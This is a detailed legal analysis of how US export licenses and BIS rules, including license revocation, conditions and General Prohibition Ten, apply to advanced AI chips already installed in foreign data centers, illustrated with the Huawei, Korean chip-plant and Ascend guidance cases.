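# Revoking US export licenses for AI chips already installed abroad: what it can and cannot compel

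## What is an export license for AI chips, and whom does it bind?

An export license is a government's written permission to send a controlled item to a stated recipient abroad for a stated use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues these licenses for most civilian goods that need one. Since October 2022, BIS has introduced rules requiring licenses for many shipments of the powerful chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. BIS may also revoke a license without notice. By then, the chips may already be in use at a data center in Abu Dhabi, for example. The effect of revocation on those chips depends on what the license permitted and whom it bound. Some chips abroad never needed a license.

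BIS takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Section 1753 of ECRA covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. BIS regulates all three through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It cites section 1753 as the basis for its July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026).

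The EAR are often called "dual-use" controls, meaning controls on goods with both civil and military applications. Under section 730.3, in the copy on CustomsMobile, they also cover purely civilian items and, in essence, anything else that warrants control and that no other agency controls exclusively. The Commerce Control List gives controlled items their classification numbers. AI chips fall chiefly under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Parallel entries ending in ".z" cover chips and computers of the same power whose main classification is elsewhere, for instance as encryption equipment. Together these are the "advanced computing items".

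### One chip from factory to data center

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a chip for an American designer and sends it to Texas, where a contractor builds it into a server. If the seller then ships the server to Abu Dhabi, that is an export, which BIS's *Part 734* defines as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. Under the same rule, a shipment that stops in Frankfurt on the way is still an export to the UAE, its destination.

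Many chips never enter the United States. If the seller ships the chip directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi, the shipment is a reexport, the movement of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. The term is slightly misleading, since the chip was never exported from the United States. A later sale to a data center in Riyadh would be a second reexport.

BIS defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The Abu Dhabi operator makes one if it sells the server to another local company, and can also make one by putting the server to a different end use without moving it. BIS relied on this definition in May 2025 when it warned, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework*, that chips already in a cloud provider's possession could need a license if their use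 changed to certain AI training for Chinese companies.

This list does not include ordinary operation. A data center that keeps running the same servers for the same user and purpose is not exporting or transferring anything, so nobody has to keep the license to ship the chips in force in order to go on using them. Other parts of the EAR do restrict use, especially where someone has broken the rules in connection with the chip, but they work through a different mechanism.

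Software keys complicate this slightly. A key that lets a customer use hardware, or renews the right to use it, has the same classification as the hardware, and permission to ship the hardware covers the key. But if the hardware shipped without needing permission and BIS later imposes a license requirement, the requirement also applies to keys sent afterwards. This provision does not cover keys that only unlock a dormant feature. Washington therefore has something to control after delivery only if the machine depends on periodic renewals from its supplier.

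### Why a chip made in Taiwan is "subject to the EAR"

"Subject to the EAR" is the regulations' term for the items and activities over which BIS claims jurisdiction. All items in the United States and all US-origin items anywhere qualify. Foreign-made goods qualify when controlled American content makes up enough of their value, usually more than 25 percent, or more than 10 percent for goods going to the most heavily sanctioned countries. For some items, any amount of controlled American content is enough.

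For AI chips, the most important provision is the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, in § 734.9(h). A chip can meet the rule's production test if it is the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR. It can also meet the test if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of listed American technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment, so one essential machine made directly from that technology or software is enough. The chip must also fall under 3A090 or a related entry, and whoever ships it must know that it is going to a location anywhere in the world, a condition that excludes almost no shipments.

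A chip remains subject to these provisions after it is sold. US-origin items are covered "wherever located", and a direct product remains a direct product after it has been bought and installed. The US rules therefore still apply when the buyer wants to resell the chip, even though it owns the chip outright.

BIS warns readers not to confuse jurisdiction with a license requirement, since an item can be subject to the EAR for its whole life and never need a license. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and formally rescinded it in the interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The interim rule left the direct product provision with its worldwide reach, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls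 a major development. BIS thus claims jurisdiction over these chips in every country but requires licenses only for some destinations, recipients and uses.

### Four lawful ways to arrive

The EAR sort countries into groups. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, while D:1 and D:4 cover other national security and missile concerns. Sending advanced chips to a country in any of these groups requires a license, unless the country is also in one of the favored groups, A:5 or A:6. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that a license is also required when the receiving company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if its data center is elsewhere. The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extended the license requirement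 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. It exempted recipients in those five countries that have a US headquarters or parent, provided that the shipper meets reporting requirements. It also added a control on data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese and other D:5 companies.

When a license is required, the most direct course is to apply for one. BIS reviews the transaction, may attach conditions, and issues a numbered license to a named holder. Of the four arrangements, only this one produces an individual license that BIS can revoke, suspend or revise.

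A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations. The shipper checks that the transaction meets the exception's terms and goes ahead, sometimes after notifying the government. Under the 2023 version of the Notified Advanced Computing exception, for example, an exporter to China or another arms-embargoed destination notified BIS of the planned shipment, and the government had 25 days to decide whether it could proceed or needed a license, according to the National Law Review. BIS withdraws an exception for everyone who relies on it by amending the regulation. It can do this quickly by the standards of US rulemaking because ECRA exempts it from the usual duties to propose a rule, take comments and delay its effect. In November 2026 BIS removed several exceptions in this way and kept one for chip manufacturing.

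Some recipients need neither a license nor an exception. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that certain parties in the UAE have been able to receive advanced chips this way since July 2026. The shipper has to establish that the ultimate consignee and all end users are approved entities in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR, with entries that cover these chips. BIS had tried a similar approach in its data center program of October 2024, which let exporters supply a vetted foreign facility under one general authorization, with security assurances from the host government (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Washington can withdraw a company's approval by taking it off the list. This prevents new license-free deliveries, but there may be no license behind the earlier ones, and so no license conditions to enforce.

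The fourth case is a chip that needed no permission when it arrived. For example, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent might have bought chips in 2025 for its own data center, with no prohibited use in view. BIS has nothing to revoke, and the original delivery remains lawful, but BIS can impose requirements on what happens to the chips next. Since November 19, 2026, selling them to another Malaysian company has required a license.

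### The parties to a license

The licensee is the person to whom BIS issues a license. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the goods, not a freight company that handles them on the way. The end user is the party that finally uses them. A cloud company that imports servers for its own data centers is both consignee and end user. In other deals, one company takes delivery and another operates the machines.

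Under section 750.7(a) of BIS's *Part 750*, a license covers only the items, end uses and parties described in the application and any letters of explanation, unless a condition narrows it further. Because the application largely sets the license's terms, a careless description of the end user can cause trouble years later. If the applicant made a false or misleading representation, or hid a material fact, the license is void from the day it was issued. Voiding a license is harsher than revoking it because it removes the permission under which the chips were shipped.

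Licenses for hardware also specify a quantity and a dollar value. Shipments may exceed the total dollar value by up to 10 percent in some circumstances, but once the licensee has shipped the full quantity, it may ship nothing more. The license can still matter after that, because section 750.7(c) allows transfers among the ultimate consignee and approved end users without a replacement license. For this to apply, the license must list them by name and location and contain no consignee-specific condition that the end user cannot meet. Other conditions may also restrict these transfers.

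The exporter must hold the license for an export and, under § 750.7(d), is responsible for its proper use and for all its terms except those directed at some other party. For a reexport, an American agent may hold the license on behalf of a foreign company, and then both are responsible. Terms directed at other parties are how a license binds a data center that never applied for it. One such term, in a rule on chip exports to China published in the Federal Register in January 2026, calls for the ultimate consignee to screen its customers so that unauthorized parties do not gain remote access to the chips.

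The licensee must tell the other parties about these conditions in writing and, if the license requires it, obtain their written acknowledgment. The record of a foreign operator's obligations may therefore be a countersigned document or just a letter from the exporter. That difference could matter a good deal if BIS later had to show that the operator knew about those obligations.

When chips are shipped from the United States, the exporter is the party BIS can most easily hold to account. The exporter can transfer the license only with BIS's approval, and only to a party subject to US jurisdiction. After delivery, however, the exporter may have no control over the chips. Whoever has them is bound by the license conditions addressed to it and by the general rules of the EAR, but the US may not be able to enforce those obligations effectively.

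### Four years to ship

A license is generally valid for four years, although BIS can set a different period at the start or extend it later. The grounds for an extension in § 750.7(g) make it fairly clear that this period limits shipping. BIS will consider more time when production lead times prevent an export or reexport within the original period, or when an unforeseen emergency prevents shipment. A server delivered under the license does not become unlicensed when the period ends, and its owner does not need to renew anything to keep using it. A supplier that still has chips to deliver needs an extension, a new license or another lawful way to ship them.

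License conditions can remain binding after delivery. Section 750.7(i) releases exporters who "have shipped" and foreign consignees who agreed to conditions once the items become eligible for a license exception or no longer need a license, provided the conditions would not apply under that new status. This release would be unnecessary if delivery ended every condition. When Washington relaxes the rules for a class of chips or recipients, it can therefore lose terms it negotiated under earlier licenses, which officials may not always want. The chips remain subject to the EAR, and the release does not excuse earlier violations.

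## What happens to delivered chips when their license is revoked or amended?

BIS's power to withdraw a license comes from § 750.8 of the EAR, *Revocation or suspension of licenses*. Its first paragraph makes every license for an export or reexport subject to "revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". The section does not define revision, suspension or revocation, or require BIS to give a reason. Because BIS may act on part of a license, it could cut off one of three approved data centers and leave the other two alone.

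Most of the rest of § 750.8 concerns goods in transit. BIS may halt a shipment, or the transaction behind it, "at any stage in the process". If the goods have already left, it may order their return or have them unloaded at a port along the way. In 2020 BIS moved the detailed version of this power to § 758.8, which lists what a carrier must do when enforcement officials order cargo back (BIS, *Revisions to Export Enforcement Provisions*, 2020). These orders go to airlines and shipping lines, so they don't reach a server already running in Abu Dhabi, and § 750.8 gives BIS no power to recall that server or switch it off.

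The phrase "at any stage in the process" is a poor fit for installation or operation, because the process is an export or reexport. Under the EAR, each of these is a shipment or transmission, which ends when the goods arrive.

The second paragraph of § 750.8 covers what happens afterward and requires only that the licensee keep its supporting documents and shipment records. These records show who received which chips, so BIS would want them in any later investigation. But the licensee is usually the exporter, and the section does not require the foreign operator to do anything.

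Revocation still has some effect on chips that have already arrived. Suppose BIS licenses 10,000 chips for two named companies in Abu Dhabi, then revokes the license after 6,000 have arrived. The exporter may not ship the other 4,000. The 6,000 stay where they are but become harder to move. While the license was in force, the two companies could usually pass chips between them under § 750.7(c), as set out in BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. That permission presumably ends with the license it came from. The supplier's permission to send spare parts and renewal keys under the license probably ends too.

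### The 2011 amendment

Before March 2011, the text of § 750.8 provided for revocation when BIS knew that someone had violated the EAR or was about to. The Federal Register's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011) removed that wording. BIS presented the change as a clarification that would make licenses consistent with license exceptions, which it could already withdraw without a violation. It wanted to be able to stop licensed exports in which the United States might "subsequently have an interest, including a foreign policy interest". BIS took no public comments, partly because it considered the rule a matter of military and foreign affairs.

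The amendment widened the grounds for revocation, but it is much less clear that it widened the effects. BIS's reasons for the amendment all concerned future transactions. For instance, it argued that a delay for comments might allow exports that the US government had an interest in preventing. BIS also classes revocation as a preventive step. eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* lists it alongside temporary denial orders, which BIS issues to prevent imminent violations.

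The change also affects what an operator can infer when its supplier loses a license. Under the old wording, a revocation suggested that BIS knew of a violation or expected one. Now BIS may revoke a license simply because US relations with the host government have worsened. A revocation alone therefore no longer gives the operator the knowledge that triggers General Prohibition Ten, the rule against using or servicing an item while knowing of a violation connected with it.

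### Is the completed export still lawful?

Revocation almost certainly applies only going forward. The best evidence is how BIS treats licenses that an applicant obtained by deceit. In 2020 it added language making those licenses "void as of the date of issuance", again describing the change as a clarification. The next sentence of § 750.7(a) refers the reader to § 750.8 and the power to revoke. BIS thus dealt with both subjects side by side but used backward-looking language only for licenses obtained by deceit.

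The duty to keep records of shipments supports this reading only weakly. It treats the shipments as made under a license, but BIS would want the same records if they had been unlawful.

The opposing argument is that § 750.8 has no clause protecting completed exports and does not expressly prevent BIS from backdating a revocation. "In whole" could also, at a stretch, mean the license from its first day. However, no reported decision or BIS guidance appears to adopt this view. It would make an exporter that had followed every rule a violator because policy later changed, and it would face the limits that American courts place on retroactive rules.

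In its May 2026 guidance on companies with Chinese and other D:5 parents, BIS assured "bona fide" data center operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing advanced chips, "until further notice". The law firm Hogan Lovells reads this passage as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. Those chips may have a violation in their history, whereas chips that arrived under a valid license do not have one merely because BIS later revoked it. The passage therefore may not mean that BIS can order properly licensed chips switched off whenever it likes.

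### Do license conditions survive revocation or expiry?

This question is harder, and more turns on it. Under BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014), breaking a condition violates the EAR and can lead to administrative or criminal penalties. (A "rider", by contrast, is explanatory text that BIS adds to a license. It imposes no duty of its own, although it does put the exporter on notice of whatever it explains.)

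The argument that license conditions survive revocation starts with § 750.7(i), which releases parties from conditions when controls are relaxed so that an item becomes eligible for a license exception or no longer needs a license. The provision does not cover revocation or expiry. If BIS had meant those to end conditions too, this was the obvious place to include them.

If a license's conditions ended with the license, the results would be odd. A license might require a data center to screen its customers and report on them. If revocation ended those duties, BIS would free the operator from supervision just when the agency had lost confidence in the arrangement. Expiry would be odder still, because a chip that arrived in the last week of a four-year license would be subject to the conditions for a week at most, while an identical chip from the first shipment would be subject to them for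 nearly four years.

BIS has also described conditions as governing goods after delivery. The validated end-user program, discussed below, lets approved factories in China and India receive controlled goods without individual licenses. In *Revisions to Authorization Validated End-User Provisions* (2012), BIS wanted recipients to know which set of conditions "governs their use of the received item(s)".

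The opposing argument, which has some merit, is that a condition is a term of a license and so ends when BIS revokes the whole license. On this view, § 750.7(i) covers only the relaxation of controls and implies nothing about other situations. An operator facing a penalty could also argue that it accepted its duties as part of a bargain that the government has since withdrawn from.

BIS may revoke a license in part, so it can avoid most of this dispute by withdrawing only the permission to ship and stating that the conditions on delivered chips remain in force. If a revocation letter does not mention the conditions, it is harder to tell whether they survive, and no reported decision or BIS guidance appears to settle the question. The better reading seems to be that they survive both expiry and complete revocation, though the case is stronger for expiry.

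If the conditions did lapse, Washington would lose less than one might expect, because many of the limits on a delivered chip come from the EAR rather than from license conditions. Since December 8, 2014, BIS has generally left out conditions that merely repeat the EAR. For example, it stopped routinely using the once-common condition "No reexport without prior authorization" because the EAR already prohibit unlicensed reexports. That prohibition would still apply after a revocation.

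Other conditions that BIS dropped are less secure. BIS used to state in licenses that nationals of embargoed countries could not have access to the goods. It now relies on the rule that a license covers only what the applicant asked for, which rules out such access if nobody requested it. But that limit comes from the scope of the license, so after a complete revocation it is open to the same objection as a condition. Duties written for a particular data center, such as customer screening or regular reports, are the most vulnerable. These may be the terms that matter most for AI chips, since a customer can use a chip remotely without anyone moving it.

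### How conditions end when controls are relaxed

When § 750.7(i) releases the parties because an exception has become available, the exception's terms and the general restrictions in § 740.2 apply. BIS explained in 2012, when it wrote the equivalent rule for validated end-users, that the goods come under those terms and "not the original conditions".

Eligibility releases the exporter and operator from the license conditions. Neither has to apply, and BIS does not have to decide that a particular condition no longer serves its purpose.

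If a data center receives chips under a license with a customer-screening condition, and BIS later allows the same chips to go there without a license, the condition ends. Section 750.7(i) has no mechanism for restoring it if BIS then withdraws that permission. BIS could argue that the release from the condition lasts only as long as the eligibility does. But the release applies when items "become eligible", which describes an event, and nothing in the text covers items that later cease to be eligible. This could become a practical problem in the UAE. If BIS took an approved entity off its list, the conditions it had negotiated for chips delivered under earlier licenses might no longer apply.

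### Can BIS revise a license to add a duty after delivery?

In the example of the 10,000 chips, 6,000 have arrived, and BIS now wants the operator to report every month on who is using the chips. BIS can clearly attach that condition to the 4,000 still to come, because it could block their export. It is uncertain whether BIS can also "revise" the license to apply the condition to the 6,000 already delivered.

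There is a reasonable argument that BIS can revise a license after the chips have been delivered. Section 750.8 lists revision separately from suspension and revocation, so revision must mean something more than stopping shipments. The section applies to "all licenses", with no exception for those the exporter has already used. License conditions can bind a consignee after delivery, so in that sense the license still has effect and can be revised. ECRA also gives BIS a broad residual power to take any other action necessary to carry out the statute, so long as other law does not prohibit it. BIS cited this authority in its rule *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025).

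The counterargument is that the license authorized a shipment, and the shipment is finished. The reasons BIS gave in 2011 for loosening § 750.8 concerned preventing future exports, not managing past ones. The rules also suggest that a foreign party's duties depend on its agreement. Section 750.7(i) refers to foreign consignees "who have agreed to such conditions". Under § 750.4(b), BIS may pause its processing deadlines while it negotiates changes to an application and gets the foreign parties to agree to them. BIS would have little reason to seek that agreement if it could impose the same terms by letter after delivery.

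Communication is also a problem, because an operator learns of its conditions from the licensee. Section 750.8 lets BIS act "without notice," but that can hardly mean an operator must obey a duty nobody has told it about. If the licensee has fallen out with the operator or gone out of business, BIS would need another way to notify the operator.

Nuclear regulations explicitly grant two powers that section 750.8 does not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses people to "receive, possess, and use" certain radioactive materials. Under the same rules, it may add requirements on possession and use to a license "at the time of issuance, or thereafter". For spent fuel and some reactor waste, the regulation in FindLaw's *Modification, revocation, and suspension of license* also lets the NRC have the nuclear material retaken as soon as it revokes the license. The comparison is only suggestive,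 because the NRC operates under different statutes and licenses continuing possession, whereas BIS licenses a movement of goods. But that difference is also a reason to doubt that BIS can add possession duties to a license after the goods have moved.

No reported decision or published BIS guidance appears to answer the question. In the example, the safer course for BIS is to revise the license so that the remaining 4,000 chips may ship only if the operator agrees in writing to monthly reports on all 10,000. The duty to report would then rest on the operator's consent. This works only while the operator still wants something from the United States, and BIS's bargaining position weakens with each delivery.

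### Huawei's suppliers, 2024

The revocations of May 2024 show fairly clearly how BIS uses this power. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had been on the Entity List since 2019, so its suppliers needed licenses, which BIS usually refuses but had granted to some. Alper, Potkin and Shepardson (2024) report in *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei* that Intel had been able to supply processors for Huawei's laptops since 2020, and that Qualcomm had been selling it older 4G chips for handsets.

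In April 2024 Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor, and Republicans in Congress complained. On May 7 the Commerce Department revoked Intel's and Qualcomm's licenses to sell chips to Huawei, with immediate effect. Both companies confirmed this in securities filings (Clarke, *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei*). Alper and colleagues describe political pressure and mention no accusation that either supplier had broken the rules. Under the pre-2011 wording of § 750.8, BIS would have had trouble justifying the revocation without evidence of an actual or impending violation.

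The reports describe only an effect on new sales. Representative Michael McCaul, who had been briefed on the decisions, told Fortune (2024) that the move was "blocking any chips sold to Huawei". The reports mention no order to return processors or withdraw laptops that contained them. The revocations also did not end all dealings between the companies. Qualcomm was still licensing its 5G patents to Huawei and had begun talks on renewing the deal.

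This evidence is limited because Commerce declined to specify which licenses it had withdrawn, and news reports cannot show everything in its letters to the companies. Still, Huawei's Intel laptops were already on sale, so a demand to take them back would have been hard to keep secret. The case is less useful for understanding license conditions, because the reports do not describe any that applied to chips Huawei had already received.

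### Korean chip plants in China, 2025

The withdrawal of validated end-user status from three chip plants in China is a better test of what happens to installed equipment. The plants were full of American machinery that their owners wanted to keep using. Validated end-user status is a general authorization, not a license, but BIS may likewise revise, suspend or revoke it. A committee of several government departments must be unanimous to grant the status but needs only a majority to remove it, according to CustomsMobile's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*.

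In a notice published on September 2, 2025, BIS removed Samsung's Chinese subsidiary, SK hynix's subsidiary and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) from the Validated End-User (VEU) list, effective December 31. SK hynix had bought the Dalian plant from Intel earlier that year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, so all three plants were Korean-owned. The operative part of the notice only deletes the three names. It has no provision requiring the return of equipment already delivered, restricting its use or confirming that the plants may keep it. BIS estimated that the change would lead to 1,000 more license applications a year, which suggests that it expected the plants to keep running and buying.

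In its press release *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS gave the companies 120 days to obtain licenses. It said it intended to approve what they needed to operate their existing plants, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. The licenses are for exports of goods and technology to the plants, not for permission to operate them. BIS could influence how the plants developed because they needed a continuing supply from abroad.

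The old restrictions on the machinery probably remained. Under § 748.15(d), items "obtained under" the authorization in China may be used only for civil purposes. BIS also limits where the recipient may use them and forbids the recipient to pass them on without authorization. These limits depend on how the recipient obtained the machine, and later removal from the list does not change that. Paragraph (h) ends item-specific conditions in the same two situations as § 750.7(i), and loss of status is not one of them.

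The text provides weaker support for inspections. BIS may review records on site, but the duty to allow this falls on exporters, reexporters and "validated end-users". A plant that has lost its validated end-user status could argue that it is no longer covered. If that argument is right, the government gave up an inspection right when it withdrew the authorization, unless it wrote a new inspection right into the licenses that followed.

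Those licenses came just before the deadline. On December 30, The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported that Washington had approved shipments of chipmaking tools to the two companies' Chinese plants for 2026. From 2027, the companies would have to apply every year, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Yearly approvals had replaced an open-ended permission, but they still governed what could be shipped to the plants.

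The parallel with a data center is imperfect. The plants belonged to companies from an allied country, and BIS may have chosen to leave their installed equipment alone regardless of what it thought the law allowed. A chip plant also depends heavily on a steady flow of parts and new tools, so an annual decision on imports gives Washington considerable influence over how it runs. A data center that already has its servers and a stock of spares could probably keep running for longer without new shipments, although it would fall behind competitors still receiving new chips.

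## When does it become unlawful to keep using an installed chip?

Running an installed chip generally needs no license, so revoking the license that covered its delivery does not make the use unlawful. Using the chip can become unlawful if there is a violation of the EAR in connection with it. The main rule is General Prohibition Ten, in BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability*. It applies when four conditions are met.

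The item must be subject to the EAR, and someone must have exported, reexported or transferred it, or be going to do so. An advanced AI chip in a foreign data center will almost always meet both conditions.

A violation must have occurred, be about to occur or be intended "in connection with the item". It can be a violation of the EAR, ECRA, a license or an order, and the person using the chip need not have committed it. If a reseller sends servers to Malaysia without a required license, the prohibition can apply to a data center that bought them in good faith. The prohibition has no time limit. It also covers violations that haven't happened yet, so a technician who knows that the owner is about to sell its servers to an unlicensed buyer may not service them now.

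Using an installed chip becomes unlawful only when the person using it knows about the violation. Under § 772.1 of the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred, which BIS may infer from willful avoidance of the facts. The law firm Freshfields, in *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, describes the standard as "knowledge or reason to know". BIS advises companies to look for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances in a transaction. An operator that honestly doesn't know its chip was smuggled may keep using it until it learns how the chip arrived.

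Finally, the person must do one of the listed acts, which include using, storing, financing, removing, disposing of and servicing the item. The prohibition therefore extends beyond the data center's operator to its bank and to the supplier that maintains its machines. BIS's *Part 764* repeats most of the list among the violations in § 764.2(e) and adds negotiations to facilitate any of these acts.

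### Why switching off is not enough

Read literally, General Prohibition Ten allows an operator that discovers a violation to do almost nothing with the servers on its own authority. The listed acts include storing, removing and disposing of them, so the prohibition covers even moving them to a warehouse after shutting them down.

Under § 764.5(g), anyone may notify BIS's Office of Export Enforcement of a violation and request permission to continue activities that would otherwise violate § 764.2(e). The request must describe how and when the violation happened, the quantity and value of the items, the parties, and the intended use. If BIS agrees, the future activities it approves are no longer violations of that section. The permission does not excuse past violations or replace a license needed to move the chips elsewhere. Returning them to the United States requires only notification.

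General Prohibition Ten is thus a poor substitute for a shutdown order, but it gives BIS influence over chips it has no power to recall. An operator that wants to comply has to tell BIS what happened and accept its decision on whether the machines may run.

BIS faced this problem in Libya. The United States ended its comprehensive embargo on the country in April 2004, but the ban on using or servicing equipment that had arrived illegally still applied. In 2005 BIS added § 764.7 to the EAR to cover what it called the "installed base". Companies could use and service the less sensitive equipment without a license, provided that they reported to BIS within 90 days everything material they knew about how it had reached Libya. More sensitive equipment required a license, which BIS would consider favorably for civil uses. Neither arrangement was open to anyone who had taken part in the original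 illegal shipment. BIS also expressly applied the ban on use and servicing to non-US third parties.

### A lawful delivery followed by revocation

General Prohibition Ten does not stop the two companies in Abu Dhabi from using the 6,000 chips that reached them before BIS revoked the license, if the exporter told the truth and everyone kept to the license's conditions. In that case, there is no violation in connection with the chips, so the operators cannot know of one.

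The same paragraph also forbids anyone to "rely upon any license or license exception" after receiving notice that BIS has suspended or revoked it. Running chips that arrived under a license does not seem to count as relying on it, though one could argue otherwise. The exporter relied on the license to ship the chips, and that reliance ended on delivery. The operator needs no license to run them.

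If a supplier has been told of the revocation and still sends a controlled spare part under the old license, that shipment is a violation, and an operator that knows this may not use the part. The same applies to anything else shipped without permission it still needs.

### A license obtained by a false statement

Suppose the exporter told BIS that the Abu Dhabi operators had no Chinese customers, when one had already signed a contract with a Chinese company. Under § 750.7(a)(2), the license is void from the day BIS issued it. The exporter therefore sent all 6,000 chips without the required license, and General Prohibition Ten applies to anyone who knows this, including an operator that had no part in the application.

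The regulation treats the license as void even if no one has noticed the false statement, so BIS does not have to make a finding first. It also does not expressly require that the applicant meant to deceive. It mentions a "material fact" only where the applicant falsified or concealed one, so on a literal reading even a trivial misstatement would be enough. BIS would be unlikely to treat a license as void over a wrong postal code, but the text does not assure operators of this.

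The case is harder when a statement was true when made but later became false. Suppose an operator told BIS that it had no Chinese customers and signed one two years later. The license is probably not void, because the statement was accurate when BIS relied on it. But § 764.2(g)(2) treats every representation as "continuing in effect" and requires whoever made it to notify BIS immediately of a material change, with no stated end date for that duty. Failing to notify BIS would itself be a violation, and BIS could argue that the violation was connected with the chips.

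### A condition breached after delivery

General Prohibition Nine forbids anyone to violate an order under the EAR or the terms or conditions of a license or license exception. If a license requires an operator to screen its customers, the operator breaches this prohibition when it stops screening them, even though the chips arrived lawfully.

General Prohibition Ten can then also apply, because the operator knows that a violation has occurred involving the chips it is running. Resuming the screening a month later would end the breach, but a violation would still have occurred. On a literal reading, the operator would need BIS's permission to keep using the chips.

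The self-disclosure rules offer some support for the literal reading, even though it looks absurd when the breach was a report filed a week late. Someone who discloses an error in an electronic export filing only has to notify BIS and correct the filing, and doesn't need permission for later dealings in the item. BIS would have had little need for this exemption if small violations never restricted what people could do with the goods afterward.

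Under a literal reading of General Prohibition Ten, any kind of violation can make continued use of a chip unlawful, because the text lists "use" among the forbidden acts and does not limit which violations count. The opposing argument is that the violation must concern how the item was supplied or where it went. The heading gives this some support, since "proceeding with transactions" does not naturally describe leaving a server running. The literal reading is probably right for a serious breach, such as giving a barred customer access to the chips. BIS is much less likely to try to stop a data center from using its chips over late paperwork.

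If revoking a license completely also ended its conditions, an operator that later stopped screening its customers would not be violating the license, and its use of the chips would remain lawful unless it broke some other rule. By revoking the whole license, BIS could therefore lose one of its best grounds for treating continued use as unlawful.

### One violation in a large cluster

AI developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, which a data center may have bought from several sellers over several years. Whether one violation makes it unlawful to use all the chips depends mainly on what the violation was.

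General Prohibition Ten applies to an "item", not to a building or a company. If 200 smuggled chips sit among 10,000 lawful ones, the prohibition applies to the 200 and probably to the machines that contain them, because BIS has applied it to "boards, servers, or assemblies" as well as to chips. A rack sold as a single system might count as one item, but treating an entire data center as one would be hard to justify.

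In practice, the operator would still have to identify the smuggled chips and keep them out of its training jobs, because a job that runs across the whole cluster uses them too. If the operator couldn't tell which chips were smuggled, the safest course would be to stop using every machine that might contain one and contact BIS.

A false statement in a license application can affect far more chips than smuggling does. It voids the license, so every chip that needed that license and arrived under it was exported in violation of the rules. A breach of a condition that applies to the whole facility, such as customer screening, is arguably connected with every chip the condition covers. Chips that arrived under another, valid license would usually be unaffected, so the operator has good reason to keep records matching each server to its license.

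### The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips

In May 2025, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* warned companies in the United States and abroad that BIS presumed the prohibition applied to Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D processors. BIS presumed the same of other chips that met the 3A090 thresholds and came from companies based in, or with parents in, China, Macau or another D:5 country.

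BIS considered it likely that Huawei and its manufacturers had used American software or technology to design the chips, or equipment derived from American technology to make them, which would make the chips subject to the EAR even though they were designed and made abroad. BIS also thought that someone had probably needed a license to send the design files to the factory, to send the finished chips back to the designer, and to involve certain companies on the Entity List. Without authorization for these steps, the chips probably resulted from a violation, and using one while knowing this would be a further violation.

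BIS said in its guidance that there was "a high probability" that a license had been needed, which matches the EAR's definition of knowledge. As Lichtenbaum (2025) writes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, BIS had therefore notified everyone of the likely violation by publishing the guidance. A company that bought Ascend chips afterward would find it hard to claim it did not know. BIS told buyers to confirm with their suppliers that the necessary authorizations existed, and promised not to take action against anyone who obtained a chip solely to analyze or test it.

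Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported that BIS considered use of the chips "anywhere in the world" a violation, whereas the guidance warned that use "risks violating" the controls. The difference may have been small in practice. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, considered the guidance effectively a prohibition for US and non-US companies alike. It also pointed out that no license exception would help, because General Prohibition Ten requires a separate waiver.

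BIS did all this without changing a regulation. Firstpost's *Trump's new salvo at China* quotes a statement that the guidance "is not a new control". If that is right, the same reasoning applies to an American-designed chip that someone shipped unlawfully. BIS could publish what it knew about the shipment, and operators that read the notice would then have the knowledge that makes further use unlawful. But BIS could not use this method against chips with no past violation, because guidance can't create one. In a penalty case, it would still have to prove a violation involving the chips at issue.

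### The reprieve of May 2026

A year later BIS was much more lenient about American chips. The license requirement for companies with Chinese or other D:5 parents dates from November 2023. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule merged it into a new worldwide requirement, so when BIS declined to enforce that rule, some companies were unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

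On May 31, 2026, BIS answered that it did. So anyone who had relied on the opposite view and sent such chips without a license had probably broken the rules, and General Prohibition Ten would apply to any operator that knew of the violation. But BIS added that, "until further notice", "bona fide operators of data centers" whose other activities complied with the EAR did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing advanced chips "because of this guidance".

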